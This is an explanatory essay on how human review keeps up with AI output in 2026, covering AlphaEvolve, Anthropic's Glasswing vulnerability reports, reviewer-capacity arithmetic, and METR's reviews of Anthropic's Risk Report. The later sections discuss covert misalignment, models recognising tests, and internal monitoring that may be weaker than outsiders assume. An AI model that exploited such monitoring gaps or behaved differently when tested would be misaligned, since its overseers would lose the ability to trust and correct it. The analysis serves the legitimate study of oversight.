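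A flaw in training code could matter more than the code's speed, because it could affect every model trained with that code, and engineers may keep the code for years. An evaluator might accept a faster program whose rounding errors differ slightly from the old one's, as long as each error was small. Engineers could train two small models, one with each program, and compare them before adopting the new code, but they would find only the differences they thought to measure. There is no evidence that AlphaEvolve has introduced a flaw of this kind.

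Customers now use the system on their own infrastructure. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a private preview on Google Cloud in December 2025, and general availability followed in July 2026. By then, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described uses that included electricity grids. A grid operator's evaluator may need to cover rarer and more dangerous events than a data centre's.

### Who could use Mythos

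Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

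These partners ran the model themselves. Anthropic also ran its models on open-source software and sent reports of flaws to the projects' maintainers. The maintainers were more like an isolated system's customers than the partners were, because they received a description of a flaw and had to decide whether to believe it and what to change.

The terms changed several times. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June. US export controls made the next version, Mythos 5, unavailable, and *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that Anthropic restored access for some US organisations after the government approved it. In October, Anthropic replaced the arrangement with three levels of access for security professionals, and existing Glasswing members moved to one called Specialized Access.

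*How to Use Claude Mythos*, from mythos.one, describes the public Claude Fable 5.1 and the restricted Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. Fable declines high-risk requests about cybersecurity and the life sciences or passes them to other Claude models. This output filter lets Anthropic sell the model widely while reserving some of its abilities for vetted customers.

### Many findings and few repairs

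Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws its models find in open-source software. The figures below come from Anthropic (2026).

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Candidates reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Candidates those firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Findings reported to maintainers, some without outside review | 5,087 |
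| Reported findings that maintainers have patched | 629 |

The security company VulnCheck counted differently, using the status of individual entries in Anthropic's public ledger. It found 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 as reported, so about 4 per cent were fixed. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity calls the result a "staggering failure".

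The 4 per cent figure is probably too low. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that Anthropic's total of 629 includes fixes that maintainers released without replying to the report. Using that total raises the share to about 12 per cent. Many of the reports were also recent, so maintainers had had little time to act on them. VulnCheck has an interest in the subject because it sells vulnerability data, but Anthropic has at least as strong an interest in making its own project look successful.

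Repairs still lag far behind reports, by Anthropic's count. In May, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed totals of 1,596 reports and 97 patches. Over the next 164 days, Anthropic reported an average of 21 flaws a day, and known patches rose by about 3 a day.

The reports also vary in quality. The outside firms confirmed 94.2 per cent of the candidates they reviewed, but they reviewed only a sixth of all candidates. Their count of real flaws includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. Almost two-thirds of the findings sent to maintainers had not gone through this review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked to receive them without it.

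The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, have had mixed results. In May, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, spent hours checking five supposedly confirmed findings from Mythos and was left with one low-severity flaw. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers decided that 19 of the 34 later reports curl published were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity and have yet to decide on nine. Curl is only one of the 680 projects that received reports, so its results may not be typical, but they show how a wrong report moves work from Anthropic to volunteers.

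Wrong severity ratings make this worse. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 per cent of findings as critical or high, while maintainers put the share at 51.3 per cent. A maintainer who trusted the model's ratings would have almost no way to decide which report to read first.

### How many reviewers it would take

The number of reviewers needed for an AI system's work is

R = nh / w

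where n is the number of outputs a week, h is the hours needed to review each one, and w is the hours a reviewer can spend on reviews each week. Between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic's models added 11,813 candidates, or about 215 a day and 1,500 a week. If each review took 4 hours and each reviewer had 30 hours a week for the job, reviewing them all would take

1,500 × 4 / 30 = 200 people.

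EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives an earlier count of 5,008 candidates reviewed by 26 August. The outside firms therefore reviewed about 20 a day from then until 2 November, which would take 19 people on the same assumptions. At that pace, they would need more than four years to review the 31,590 candidates still waiting, even if the models found no more.

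The 4-hour review time is an assumption, but the gap between 215 new candidates and 20 reviews a day doesn't depend on it. A cheaper model would not help much either, because a 4-hour review at $100 an hour costs $400, which would buy 3.2 million output tokens, or more than two million words, at the original Mythos price.

A report that includes a working demonstration of the flaw can take less time to review. Cornelißen runs a small AI-assisted search that checks each finding and attaches evidence before reporting it. Projects have fixed 80 per cent of its 120 findings, a much higher rate than Anthropic's. However, the findings come from only 15 projects, and Cornelißen acknowledges that checking each finding limits how many the search can report.

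More reviewers would also send more confirmed flaws to the same maintainers. Experts interviewed for Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* regard repair as the real bottleneck. Donations can pay for some repairs, and Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security organisations when it launched Glasswing. But new contributors need time to learn a project's code before they can repair it safely.

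In November 2026, Anthropic cut the time maintainers have to repair a flaw before it may publish the details from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for others (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). A long wait is less useful if other people are likely to find the same flaw with their own AI models. The number of ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 to more than 1,600 between September and November, which suggests that this happens often. But publishing the details of an unrepaired flaw also shows attackers where to look.

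Each entry in Anthropic's ledger contains a hash of the finding's details, so readers can check that the details Anthropic later publishes match what it originally recorded. The hash can't reveal a flaw that the model noticed but didn't report. Maintainers could look for omissions by scanning the same code with an unrelated model, though that would produce still more reports to review.

### Reasons to loosen the restrictions

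Review is slow and expensive, so a developer that insists on it gives an advantage to competitors that don't. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that if one company kept its AI too constrained to act, a more reckless developer would control the future. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also considers a commercial race to the bottom a real danger, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he argues that companies can also push each other to be more careful, because good practices attract staff and customers. He writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

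Customers add to the pressure to give a model more access, because one that can read email and use the web is more useful to them than one that only produces text. It can therefore bring in more revenue. An isolated model could not do some of the work in Project Glasswing, such as penetration testing, which requires trying to break into a running system and seeing how it responds.

The work of reviewing a model's output can become a reason to give the model tools. A model that can run a program can demonstrate a crash, which saves a reviewer from reproducing it. The model could do this on a copy of the software in a sealed test environment, without an open internet connection. But building a realistic copy of a hospital's network costs more than connecting the model to the real one, and a customer in a hurry may choose the cheaper option.

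### Products that are cheap to check

A company can profit from a narrow, restricted product even if a rival earns more from a general assistant, just as a pump maker can prosper without leading the engineering industry. The argument that a constrained developer would lose control of the future is about who builds the most powerful AI, not whether a single product is profitable.

AlphaEvolve is a good candidate because its evaluator rejects most of the output using almost no human time. Suppose a model writes 20,000 programs, the evaluator rejects all but five, and engineers spend 40 hours on each of those, or 200 hours in total. People can't cut a list of 20,000 possible software flaws to the best five, because each could be a separate flaw, and reviewing them all at 4 hours each would take 80,000 hours. The five programs may also save money every day for years, as the Borg program does.

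Machine-checked proofs have a similar advantage, since a computer can reject failed attempts. Google has made AlphaEvolve generally available, which suggests that it expects enough customers for this kind of service, although that isn't evidence that the service makes a profit.

What people can measure limits the market for such products. An engineer can score a sorting program in seconds, but a manager has no comparable way to score a decision to close a factory. Customers also have to write an evaluator before they get anything useful, whereas they can give a chatbot a vague request right away. Narrow products can support a business, but they probably can't replace general models for most of the work people want done.

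### Use inside the developer

A developer can refuse to sell a model and still use it heavily itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers models as of 15 July. The most capable was Model 2, an internal model slightly stronger overall than Mythos 5. In the report, Anthropic argues that misaligned models are more likely to cause a catastrophe through its own use of them than through customers' use. A model used inside the company can affect the code, experiments and training of later models.

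Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February. It argued that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent most of the remaining harm. Those safeguards include code review and automated monitoring of models' activity inside the company. Anthropic also said it could be wrong because, for example, models might recognise tests more often than it believed or gain new abilities suddenly as they grew.

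In October, the evaluation organisation METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would assume.

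Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it. The reviewers described their work as relatively lightweight and based it only on the company's internal version of the report, so they checked Anthropic's argument without collecting much evidence of their own.

A safety argument that depends on limited capabilities weakens as models improve. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. It judged the model unlikely to be able to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue. But the tasks were not hard enough to establish an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do.

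In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was less reassuring. It concluded that the July models posed a low risk but had plausibly crossed the threshold that Anthropic uses as an early warning of automated research. METR saw extensive private data for the review.

The public could see much less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative about how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. That is a sensible reason, but it means that competition makes it harder for outsiders to check how a developer uses its own models.

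### A waiting period for stronger models

On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed legally requiring developers to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable new model internally to improve future models. A government agency could extend the wait. Amodei wants to prevent a cycle in which each model builds its successor without human understanding. However, he opposes a general pause in AI development, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build the technology first.

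Anthropic has begun with a shorter wait of 14 days, which it calls an experiment. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading that day, which is weak evidence that investors didn't see the plan as a great sacrifice.

Several critics think the proposed wait is too short. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

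The delay is short because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. For example, suppose researchers work 2.5 times as fast with the old model as without AI, and 3 times as fast with the new one. In 60 days with the old model, they do 150 days' worth of unaided work instead of 180. With the new model, they then make up the missing 30 days' worth in 10 days. The delay is longer if each new model is a large improvement, and delays add up over successive models.

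In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, supports the idea but wants a longer wait. He estimates, with high uncertainty, that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. He expects the six-week training delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. He would prefer a pause while the United States and China negotiate an agreement, because he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) also wants development to stop and considers 14 days wholly inadequate.

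These estimates depend on a speculative model of how quickly AI research will speed up, and they measure only the delay. Waiting could also help reviewers find problems before a model begins to shape its successors. Anthropic's outside firms managed 20 reviews a day for software flaws. At that rate, reviewers could examine 280 pieces of a new model's work in 14 days, or 1,200 in 60. That might be enough to catch a common fault, but probably not a rare one.

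Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to research aimed at making future models more capable. During the wait, the company's staff can still use the new model to write other software, including software that later models will run on.
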